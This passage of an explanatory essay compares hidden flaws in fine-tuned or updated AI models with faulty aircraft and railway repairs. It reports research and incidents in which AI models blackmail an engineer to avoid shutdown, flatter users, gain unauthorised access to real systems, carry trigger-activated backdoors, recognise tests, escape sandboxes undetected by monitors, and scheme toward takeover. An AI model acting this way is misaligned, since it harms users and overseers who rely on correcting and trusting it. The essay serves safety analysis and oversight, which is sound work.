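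*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) compared models' internal activity before and after fine-tuning. When the activity from a test question overlapped more with the activity from the training requests, fine-tuning tended to shift the two in more similar directions. Nobody can list every request that overlaps with the training examples in a model with billions of weights, so developers can only test a sample.

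### Insecure code and bad advice

According to Zhang and colleagues, Qi and colleagues found in 2023 that fine-tuning a model on harmful examples could damage its safety training, and that even harmless examples could do some damage.

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each with an answer that contained a security hole and no warning about it. When they then asked the model questions unrelated to code, such as how to make a quick buck, it sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts or gave dangerous medical advice. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) puts the share of such answers at about 20 per cent. Broadly harmful behaviour that appears in an AI model after training on a narrow task is called *emergent misalignment*.

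Betley's team also trained models on two control datasets. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. Neither dataset made the model broadly misaligned in the team's tests. Insecure code alone was therefore not enough to cause the effect, and the team suggested that the effect depended on whether the answers implied bad intentions.

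Bad training data other than insecure code can also cause emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports that training on wrong answers in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, caused it, while training on correct answers in the same subjects did not. One model trained on bad car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank when a user needed money quickly. Quanta Magazine (2025) reports that researchers at Imperial College London found higher rates of misalignment after training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports than after training on insecure code.

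Measured rates of emergent misalignment depend heavily on the questions and on who grades the answers. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) gives 17 to 35 per cent across several models and subjects. A forum post, *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment*, argues that the usual grading method counts some bad answers that shouldn't count. In the post's tests, that method reported emergent misalignment even in a small model fine-tuned on ordinary, harmless datasets.

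It is less clear how often fine-tuning on ordinary data causes real trouble, and the evidence is much weaker than it is for deliberately bad examples. Zhang and colleagues trained models on chemistry answers that people had written for a public forum. The lowest-rated answers caused more misalignment, but the highest-rated ones caused some too. Wang and colleagues found broad misalignment from human-written data only when the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned.

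### A character the model already knew

To find the cause, Wang and colleagues used a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into features that each tend to respond to a particular kind of text. They compared about two million features before and after fine-tuning. A "toxic persona" feature, which responds to quotations from morally questionable characters, affected misalignment the most.

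Strengthening this feature in the original GPT-4o made it misaligned, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models suppressed their misalignment. This is better evidence of causation than a correlation would be.

One explanation starts with pre-training, in which a model reads text by and about many kinds of people. Code with unannounced security holes is more likely to come from a malicious character than a helpful one. Fine-tuning on such code can therefore lower the loss by making the model more like the malicious character, which also changes its answers about money and medicine. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports finding the persona in a model before any fine-tuning, which supports this explanation.

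Zhang and colleagues are more cautious, saying the persona account may be more correlational than mechanistic. The model's activity before fine-tuning predicted 20 to 50 per cent of the variation in later alignment scores, which suggests that the original model matters a good deal but leaves much unexplained.

Wang and colleagues took the model that had learned from insecure code and trained it on about 120 examples of secure code, which cut its misaligned answers to 0.1 per cent. Training it on correct health advice instead cut them to 0.5 per cent. But the model repaired with health advice was still more likely to show the original fault, writing insecure code, than the one repaired with secure code.

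### Training on the test

A repair can also fit the test too closely. In 2025 Anthropic, which makes Claude, published a study in which models from several developers faced fictional ethical dilemmas. Some blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues traced Claude's behaviour to a gap in its safety training in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026). Almost all of that training consisted of conversations in which the model did not use tools to act by itself. In unfamiliar situations it seemed to fall back on patterns from pre-training, which included science fiction about dangerous AIs.

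The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 dilemmas like those in the test, in which the AI always behaved well. This lowered its rate of misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 per cent. Training on examples in which the AI also explained its ethical reasons cut the rate to about 3 per cent, and a larger set cut it to about 1 per cent. But training on cases like the test did not reduce misalignment on separate automated audits.

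A different dataset, in which a user faced the dilemma and the AI gave advice, worked better. It matched the best result on the test with about one twenty-eighth as much text, and the model trained on it also had the best overall score on a broader assessment.

Training a model on cases like those in a test can hide flaws from that test, much as the doubler on the China Airlines 747 covered the scratches where an inspector would have looked for them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had trained on dilemmas like those in a blackmail test and almost never blackmailed anyone in it, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

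### Flaws that appear only on cue

Betley's team also fine-tuned a model to write insecure code only when a certain marker appeared in the request. The broader misalignment appeared only with the marker, so a tester who didn't know the marker would have seen a normal model. In *Emergent Misalignment & Realignment*, Tennant, Timm and colleagues reproduced the basic effect in smaller models and found that such triggers could take less data to create.

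A trigger can also arise by accident. When Betley's team worded its questions like coding tasks, the model trained on ordinary insecure code gave misaligned answers 65 per cent of the time, up from 20 per cent. Dubiński and colleagues then examined some common ways to prevent or repair the problem, with and without such cues.

| Attempted remedy | Model | Misaligned answers, standard questions | With a cue from the training data |
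|---|---|---|---|
| Mix good examples into the training data (20% insecure code) | GPT-4o | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| The same, with 90% insecure code | GPT-4o | Under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| Train on 10,000 good examples afterwards | GPT-4o | Near zero | 0.41% |
| Say in the request that the insecure code is for teaching | GPT-4.1 | Near zero | 7.1% |

Mixing in good examples mostly hid the flaw. Training on good examples afterwards removed nearly all of it, though an error rate of 0.41 per cent on certain requests could still cause trouble if the model received enough of them. Betley's second control had looked harmless, but the last row shows an exception. The effect was clear only in GPT-4.1, since GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 0.3 per cent of the time with the same cue.

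The cue that triggers a hidden flaw can be hard to guess. Another remedy, *inoculation prompting*, adds an instruction during training that asks for or excuses the bad behaviour, so that the training is less likely to change the model's general character. Anthropic has used it in training Claude and reported that it cut emergent misalignment by 75 to 90 per cent. Dubiński and colleagues tried it on models whose training data gave them a Hitler persona. Without special instructions, most of the models rarely or never claimed to be Hitler. But the persona often came back when an instruction resembled the one used in training, even one with the opposite meaning, such as "Never adopt any unexpected characters".

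Their experiments were small, and the version of inoculation prompting closest to Anthropic's method left less of the flaw behind. Still, Anthropic's own researchers had found a similar gap. Conventional safety training removed misalignment from a model's chat answers, but up to 70 per cent of it remained in some tests where the model carried out tasks by itself.

Checking the training data helps only partly. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) found in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Homeopathic Learning* that judging examples one at a time can underestimate what a model will learn from all of them together.

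A rare cue can be missed in testing and still turn up constantly in use. Suppose one request in 100,000 contains the cue and a fifth of those requests get a harmful answer. A test of 10,000 typical requests would have about a 2 per cent chance of producing a harmful answer, but a service that answers 100 million requests a day would produce about 200 a day. The flaw would be active from the first day but stay hidden until somebody recognised the pattern.

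### Fixes that a later change undoes

The loose wire at Clapham Junction became dangerous when the technician changed the relay beside it. Developers also keep working on models they have already repaired, and later training can overwrite the effects of earlier training, which researchers call *catastrophic forgetting*. Qi's finding that harmless examples can weaken safety training is probably a case of it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that when this happens, a model may partly revert to its pre-trained behavior.

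OpenAI used an internal version of GPT-4o for evaluations, without the usual training to refuse harmful requests. When Wang and colleagues tested it, they found a previously unknown flaw: it sometimes suggested suicide to vulnerable users who had not asked about it. Fine-tuning on harmless human-written data made this worse.

Developers sometimes try to make a model forget dangerous information, a process called *unlearning*. Researchers have found that some of the information can return after unrelated routine processing, such as compressing the model to make it cheaper to run, evidently because the unlearning only hid the information.

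Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of training Claude on documents about its principles survived a further stage of training. That stage was also about avoiding harm, so it was a fairly gentle test. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that automated researchers could reduce several alignment failures, but it had not tested whether the gains would survive extensive training on other tasks. Developers need to know whether they would, because much of a model's later training is meant to improve its abilities.

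A change to the software around a model can also remove a safeguard. In August and early September 2025, three bugs in the systems that run Claude gave some users worse answers. The longest-running bug affected a small share of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 from 5 August and became more common from 29 August until Anthropic fixed it on 4 September, according to company dates quoted on a software developer's blog (Willison, 2025). In the worst hour, it affected 16 per cent of that model's requests (InfoQ, 2025). Another bug corrupted some output for up to nine days.

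The third bug was in a *compiler*, the program that translates engineers' code into instructions for the chips. Anthropic's engineers had reportedly put in a workaround months earlier for a related fault. In August they rewrote the code, believed they had fixed the cause, and removed the workaround. Removing it exposed a deeper fault that had been in the compiler all along. American Airlines' engineers made a similar error when they replaced the approved way of removing an engine without working out what it protected.

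The three bugs overlapped, which made them harder to find. Anthropic said each caused different symptoms at different rates on different hardware, so users' reports did not point to a single cause. Some users suspected the company of weakening the model on purpose. Anthropic denied this, and Willison (2025) quotes its statement that "infrastructure bugs alone" were responsible.

Something similar happened the next spring with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), three unrelated product changes affected different users at different times. The model's weights had not changed.

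### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o is the best-documented case of a released model whose behaviour went wrong after a deliberate change. The company wanted to improve the model's personality and make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of past conversations and more recent data. But the new version was *sycophantic*, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans.

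OpenAI trains such updates partly by *reinforcement learning*. The model writes answers, a set of *reward signals* scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and people often approve of answers that agree with them. Each of the update's changes had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI's first, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

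The update passed its checks before release:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Standard tests of ability and behaviour | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new version |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some said the model "felt" slightly off |
| Test for sycophancy | None existed in the release process |

OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but its testers did not explicitly report it, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. The company gave more weight to the good results from the tests and the trial than to the testers' impressions, and released the update. It later described the release as "the wrong call".

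The trial couldn't have settled the question, because it measured whether users liked the answers, and people can like flattery. The mechanic at Birmingham was misled in a similar way, because the slipping threads of the wrong bolts felt like a screwdriver reaching its set torque. The experts' impressions were vague, but they were the only evidence that didn't depend on users' approval.

OpenAI began releasing the ChatGPT update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. It watched early reactions over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night, to reduce the problem quickly, the company changed the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. On Monday 28 April it began a *rollback* to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

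The system prompt is another suspected cause of the flattery. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator had compared the prompts from before and after the rollback and found differences that might explain it. But OpenAI had changed the prompt on the Sunday as an emergency measure, so differences would be expected whether or not the original wording caused the flattery. OpenAI's own explanation, that the problem came from training, is more detailed, but outsiders can't check it.

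About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI acknowledged that such behaviour could raise concerns about mental health, emotional dependence and risky decisions. Neither of its accounts describes a specific injury.

### How long the faults lasted

The flaw that took longest to discover in these cases was in a test environment, not in training. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions on which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic disclosed three incidents in July 2026 after searching about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed some transcripts, and the company did not find the fourth incident, from January, until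 August.

| Case | Time until discovery or correction | Known harm |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, 2025 | Three days to the first correction, about five to the end of the rollback | Flattering and unsuitable advice; no specific injury reported |
| Claude routing bug, 2025 | 30 days | Worse answers |
| Claude Code changes, 2026 | About six weeks of complaints | Worse performance |
| Gap in Claude 4's safety training | Anthropic noticed the behaviour during training and published its explanation about a year later | Blackmail only in fictional tests |
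| Misconfigured security test, January 2026 | About seven months | Unauthorised access to another organisation's systems |

None of these cases was a disaster. Emergent misalignment, the most alarming of the side effects, has been seen mainly in experiments designed to produce it.

These delays are much shorter than the seven years before the Japan Air Lines joint failed, partly because so many people use these models that an obvious fault soon shows up. Unlike airlines, developers can also withdraw every copy of a bad update within about a day and search old conversations for earlier failures. After finding the January incident, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

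But the known cases are biased towards faults that people notice quickly. ChatGPT appeared only in late 2022, so no flaw in a widely used chatbot has had time to lie dormant for seven years. Developers also replace their models often, and may retire one before anyone sends the request that would have exposed its flaw. Whether the next model has the same flaw depends partly on whether it is trained on the same data.

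## Checking a changed AI model before and after release

Developers who change a model can work in much the same order as a repair team. The table matches each step with the corresponding repair step and an accident in which that repair step went wrong.

| Releasing a changed model | Matching step in a repair | Where the repair step failed |
|---|---|---|
| State the intended change | Written instruction | Japan Air Lines 123: nobody recorded the cut in the plate |
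| Compare old and new versions on many tests | Functional test and conformity check | Clapham Junction: nobody counted the wires |
| Have other people check | Independent inspection | British Airways 5390: no rule required one |
| Release in stages | Trial on a few aircraft | American Airlines 191: the trial used a roomier version of the DC-10 |
| Monitor the model in use | Scheduled inspection | Alaska Airlines 261: the interval was too long |
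| Keep the old version ready | None, because a crew can't undo a repair in flight | |

AI developers have no equivalent of an approved maintenance manual for these steps. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before release, wants to help develop one. The institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that AI progress has outpaced several ways of managing risk. The institute hopes shared good practice will later inform formal standards, but it isn't trying to impose requirements.

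### Stating the change and comparing versions

A written statement of the intended change helps testers distinguish side effects from intended effects. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy when it updated GPT-4o in April 2025. A useful statement would list what should change, what should stay the same and how to test both.

OpenAI now does part of this for the most serious risks, which it defines to include contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in one incident. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* commits the company to recording why it considers a model's risks acceptable and what foreseeable conditions could make that reasoning fail. With a note like that in the China Airlines logbook, later engineers would have known that the scratched skin was still there.

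Developers then run the same tests on both versions. The difference between the two results is often more informative than either alone, as it would have been for the wear readings on Alaska's jackscrew. But small changes are hard to detect with small test sets. Suppose an update raises the rate of some harmful answer from one in 1,000 requests to three. With 1,000 test requests, the old version would give about one harmful answer and the new version about three, a gap that could easily be due to chance. With 10,000 requests, the counts would be about 10 and 30, a gap that would be very unlikely without a real change.

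The test setup also has to stay the same. OpenAI points out that a model's results on long tasks depend on its *harness*, the software that gives it tools and keeps track of its work. If a developer changes the model and the harness together, the score could improve even though the model got worse.

### Checks by outsiders

According to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of company leaders recommends safeguards, senior management accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decision. All three groups are part of the company that wants to release the model. The inspector for the bulkhead repair in Tokyo likewise worked for Boeing, the company making the repair.

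Outside testers have usually seen only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late. Developers use their models internally long before release, and a misaligned model could do damage during that time, for example by interfering with the training of its successor. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, which testers can't see by questioning a finished model.

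In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI each promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with access like an employee's. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had begun this work. The team has six people, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), and Anthropic can require them to redact some sensitive findings.

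OpenAI followed on 16 November with pilots involving four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo is sending six people for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains that they will look for attempts by models to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors, and may publicly describe the limits of their access. Transluce has six weeks to judge OpenAI's own alignment tests. Its pilot is especially relevant to hidden flaws, because passing those tests means little if they can't detect deception.

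Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the pilot falls short of the promised employee-level access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also describes the pilot as much more restrictive than that.

Giving an outside reviewer access doesn't guarantee that the public can check the reviewer's conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to keep useful information from other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions, but readers have to trust its judgement, though this kind of review is much better than the signature check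 at Renton.

### Which changes count as major

A full assessment of every small update would be impractical, so each company has rules about what triggers one. For models covered by the EU's AI Act, OpenAI commits to a new assessment if it has good grounds to think its reasons for accepting the risks no longer hold. Its examples are further training that materially changes a model's capabilities, a new use that materially increases risk, and a serious incident.

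Every six months OpenAI decides whether the published reports on its most capable models need updating. It won't update a report if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed, if a more capable model is due within a month, or if it considers the model "similarly safe or safer". It may run lighter tests when it releases an updated model.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) calls for a report on the risks of all the company's public models every three to six months. Between reports, a newly released public model needs a separate analysis only if it is significantly more capable than those already analysed. A model used only inside the company needs one if it significantly increases certain risks, and that analysis is due within 30 days.

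These rules are better at catching a more capable model than a worse-behaved one. Training on insecure code can change a model's character without making it more capable, and an update that makes a model flatter users would probably fall well below the threshold for catastrophic harm. OpenAI's wording is broad enough to cover a change in character, but somebody has to suspect the change first. Both companies also publish test results with major releases, so smaller changes don't go entirely unchecked. Still, airlines have wrongly classed maintenance work as minor. American Airlines did so with its forklift method and China Airlines with its tail repair, which kept both jobs away from people who might have questioned them.

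### Releasing in stages and going back

A staged release limits the number of people a flaw can reach, but rare flaws may still get through. In the last section's hypothetical example, a flaw produced about 200 harmful answers a day in 100 million requests. If the developer sent 1 per cent of those requests to the new version, it would produce about two harmful answers a day in a million requests. The developer would need good monitoring or a user complaint to notice them.

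Developers can also hold a model back. Eadicicco (2026) reported on 30 November that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up (*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

A developer has to keep the old system prompt and software as well as the old weights to roll back to an earlier version within about a day, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. Older weights wouldn't have helped Claude Code's users in 2026, because the faults were in the product around an unchanged model. A rollback also can't recall messages a model has already sent or repair files it has damaged. It works better for a chatbot than for an *agent*, a model that carries out tasks with tools by itself.

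### No drawing to check against

At Clapham Junction, a drawing showed how many wires belonged on each terminal, but no such drawing exists for a model's weights. Training sets billions of these numbers, and no engineer can say what any one of them should be. Developers can check that they've loaded the right file, but they can't check its contents part by part, so they depend on functional tests, which can miss a dormant fault.

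*Interpretability*, the study of what happens inside a model, is the closest substitute. Audits can already find some things that ordinary tests miss, such as OpenAI's "toxic persona" feature, though the researchers knew beforehand that the model had gone wrong. Anthropic has used similar methods to look for signs that a model is treating a situation as a test even when it doesn't write this down.

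Audits can't yet show that a model has no hidden flaws. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues (2026), in *Loss of Oversight*, interviewed 25 experts about ways of overseeing AI. Simple probes, which look for one known pattern in a model's activity, are beginning to appear in commercial systems. More advanced methods help with experimental audits but aren't mature enough for most safety-critical decisions. An auditor who knows which pattern to look for has a fair chance of finding it, but often nobody has thought of the dormant flaw.

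The alternative is to train models well enough to behave properly in situations nobody tested. Jack Lindsey, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. If so, a good test result is weak evidence of how a model will handle requests unlike those in the test.

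### Models that recognise tests

Unlike a cracked bulkhead, which inspection does not change, an AI model can respond to signs that it is being tested. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes an alignment test in which a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered, in 96 per cent of cases, that it might be in such a test.

Considering that it might be in a test doesn't necessarily change what a model does. Anthropic's audits looked for cases where it did. An automated judge scored the model's internal activity, giving a high score only if awareness of a test appeared to shape a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports high scores in 43 per cent of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic says almost nothing about whether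 the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

The objection is fair, because a reader can't tell from the score how far to discount a good result. Researchers could learn more by weakening the internal signal and repeating the test, much as OpenAI's team did with the persona feature. If the model then behaved worse, the original result was too favourable.

Models can also mistake real situations for tests. In July 2026, during a security exercise that AISI ran with internet access, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in nine of 43 runs, once trying to get malicious code into a real software project. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the exercise in simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also often attacked in situations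 where it said, when asked directly, that real people would be harmed. Other developers' models gave similar results.

The investigators therefore advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. That seems right, because a model that attacks whenever it wrongly concludes that no real people are involved is dangerous, however it would behave if it knew the truth.

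Monitoring after release has weakened too. Developers often use one model to monitor another's actions and written reasoning. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) found that reading the reasoning can catch far more than watching actions and outputs alone. But newer models can do more work without writing it down. AISI estimates that GPT-6 Astra can solve, without written working, maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models could only solve problems that would take about six minutes.

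The Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技, in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), reports AISI's results from the test conditions that were hardest for a monitor. Models tried to escape from the weakest of several simulated *sandboxes* (restricted computing environments) while the monitor saw only their actions. With its safeguards off, Mythos 5.2 escaped undetected in 45 per cent of the runs in which it tried, compared with under 15 per cent for earlier models. It refused to try in 64 per cent of runs, so about 16 per cent of all its runs ended in an undetected escape. The monitor still caught almost every escape that needed the most complicated actions.

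### Where the comparison with repairs holds

A changed AI model most resembles a faulty repair in how its flaws stay hidden. Its tests may lack the cue that triggers a flaw, just as signal WF138 passed its test before anyone moved the wire. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) separately discusses *context-dependent misalignment*, bad behaviour that appears only in certain situations. Anthropic rates the expected harm from unknown, severe cases as low, but accepts that some forms may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

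Lost records are a problem in both fields. Without a record of what data went into each stage of training and why a safeguard exists, a later engineer may remove the safeguard. One goal in Anthropic's policy is to collect and keep logs of all critical AI development work.

The comparison is weaker on ageing, because a model's weights don't wear out and so the number of requests answered can't be used to set an inspection interval. But the conditions around the model change as developers connect it to new tools and users find new things to ask. The test desk at Waterloo didn't wear out either, but it stopped matching the railway when another team rewired the points. A developer should therefore recheck an unchanged model when its use changes, which is one of OpenAI's triggers for rechecking.

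Because copies of a model are identical, inspecting one covers them all. But any flaw is also in every copy from the first day, so the earlier estimate of how flawed units accumulate doesn't apply. If the cue for the flaw is something that every copy meets at once, such as a date or a piece of news, there may be no early failure to warn anyone.

Repeated inspection also helps less, because several tests that a model recognises for the same reason may all miss the same flaw.

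### A flaw with no second chance

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that people may be unable to learn from the failures of a very capable AI the way the aviation industry learned from its crashes.

One argument starts from how models are made. Developers train a model and don't write its goals, so its goals may differ from the intended ones in ways nobody can read from the weights. While the model is weak, acting against its developers would gain it nothing, so its good behaviour is poor evidence of what it would do if it could succeed. A model capable enough to understand this would also have a reason to behave well in tests. Every test therefore happens while humans can still stop the model, and the first trial under real conditions comes when they no longer can. If that trial fails, nobody can roll the system back, and nobody may be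 left to investigate the failure.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with space probes, which engineers test at length but can't reach after launch. The low-pressure leak test on the Japan Air Lines bulkhead is another parallel, but Boeing at least knew how much greater the load in flight would be. A developer can't calculate how far a test falls short of a situation in which a model could really escape control. The findings on test recognition make the argument more plausible than it was a few years ago, but no model tested has shown the ability or the lasting intention that the argument requires.

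Supporters of *gradual deployment* reply that AI need not advance in one great leap. If each model is only slightly more capable than the last, its developers can test it in conditions close to those it will work in, and use older, better-understood models to watch it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the chance of disaster is not fixed but determined by developers' choices, and proposes laws to limit the speed of development, including a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build its successor. The case for gradual deployment is weak where it assumes small steps, since Anthropic's own risk report lists among its limitations that a model's capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow.

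Many smaller failures should come before a disaster. Flawed models will try things they are not good enough to get away with, and people will catch them, as happened in AISI's exercise. Developers also have an advantage over airlines because hundreds of millions of users expose models to far more situations than any fleet meets. The failures of 2025 and 2026 have already changed how developers test. But warnings help only if people correct the cause. Eastern Airlines kept blaming its mechanics for faulty oil plugs and seals until it nearly lost an aircraft. Developers who train away each visible failure could likewise leave the cause in place, especially if the training works only in narrow contexts.

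In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI to be transformative and to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones, so a system that proves hard theorems may be far less able to outmanoeuvre governments and companies. They want to reform institutions and strengthen society's resilience, its ability to absorb and recover from failures, which they call the most neglected defence. On this view, a flawed model would face many other obstacles, so no single release is the last chance to prevent harm.

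Resilience works best against failures that don't target the defences. On the Japan Air Lines 747, a single burst disabled all four hydraulic systems because their pipes ran close together. Yudkowsky and Soares would expect a hostile superintelligence to look for shared weaknesses like this. Kapoor and colleagues could answer that this assumes a superintelligence, and that the two sides disagree partly about whether AI will reach that point before institutions adapt.

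The disagreement is largely about whether failures before the critical point resemble those after it. Evidence from today's models can show whether gradual deployment is working, but it can't settle that question. The case for small steps gets stronger if tests on each new model keep predicting how it behaves in use, and weaker if serious misbehaviour keeps appearing only after a model has passed its tests. Outsiders could judge this only if companies published both their predictions and their later failures, and much of the evidence is currently redacted.
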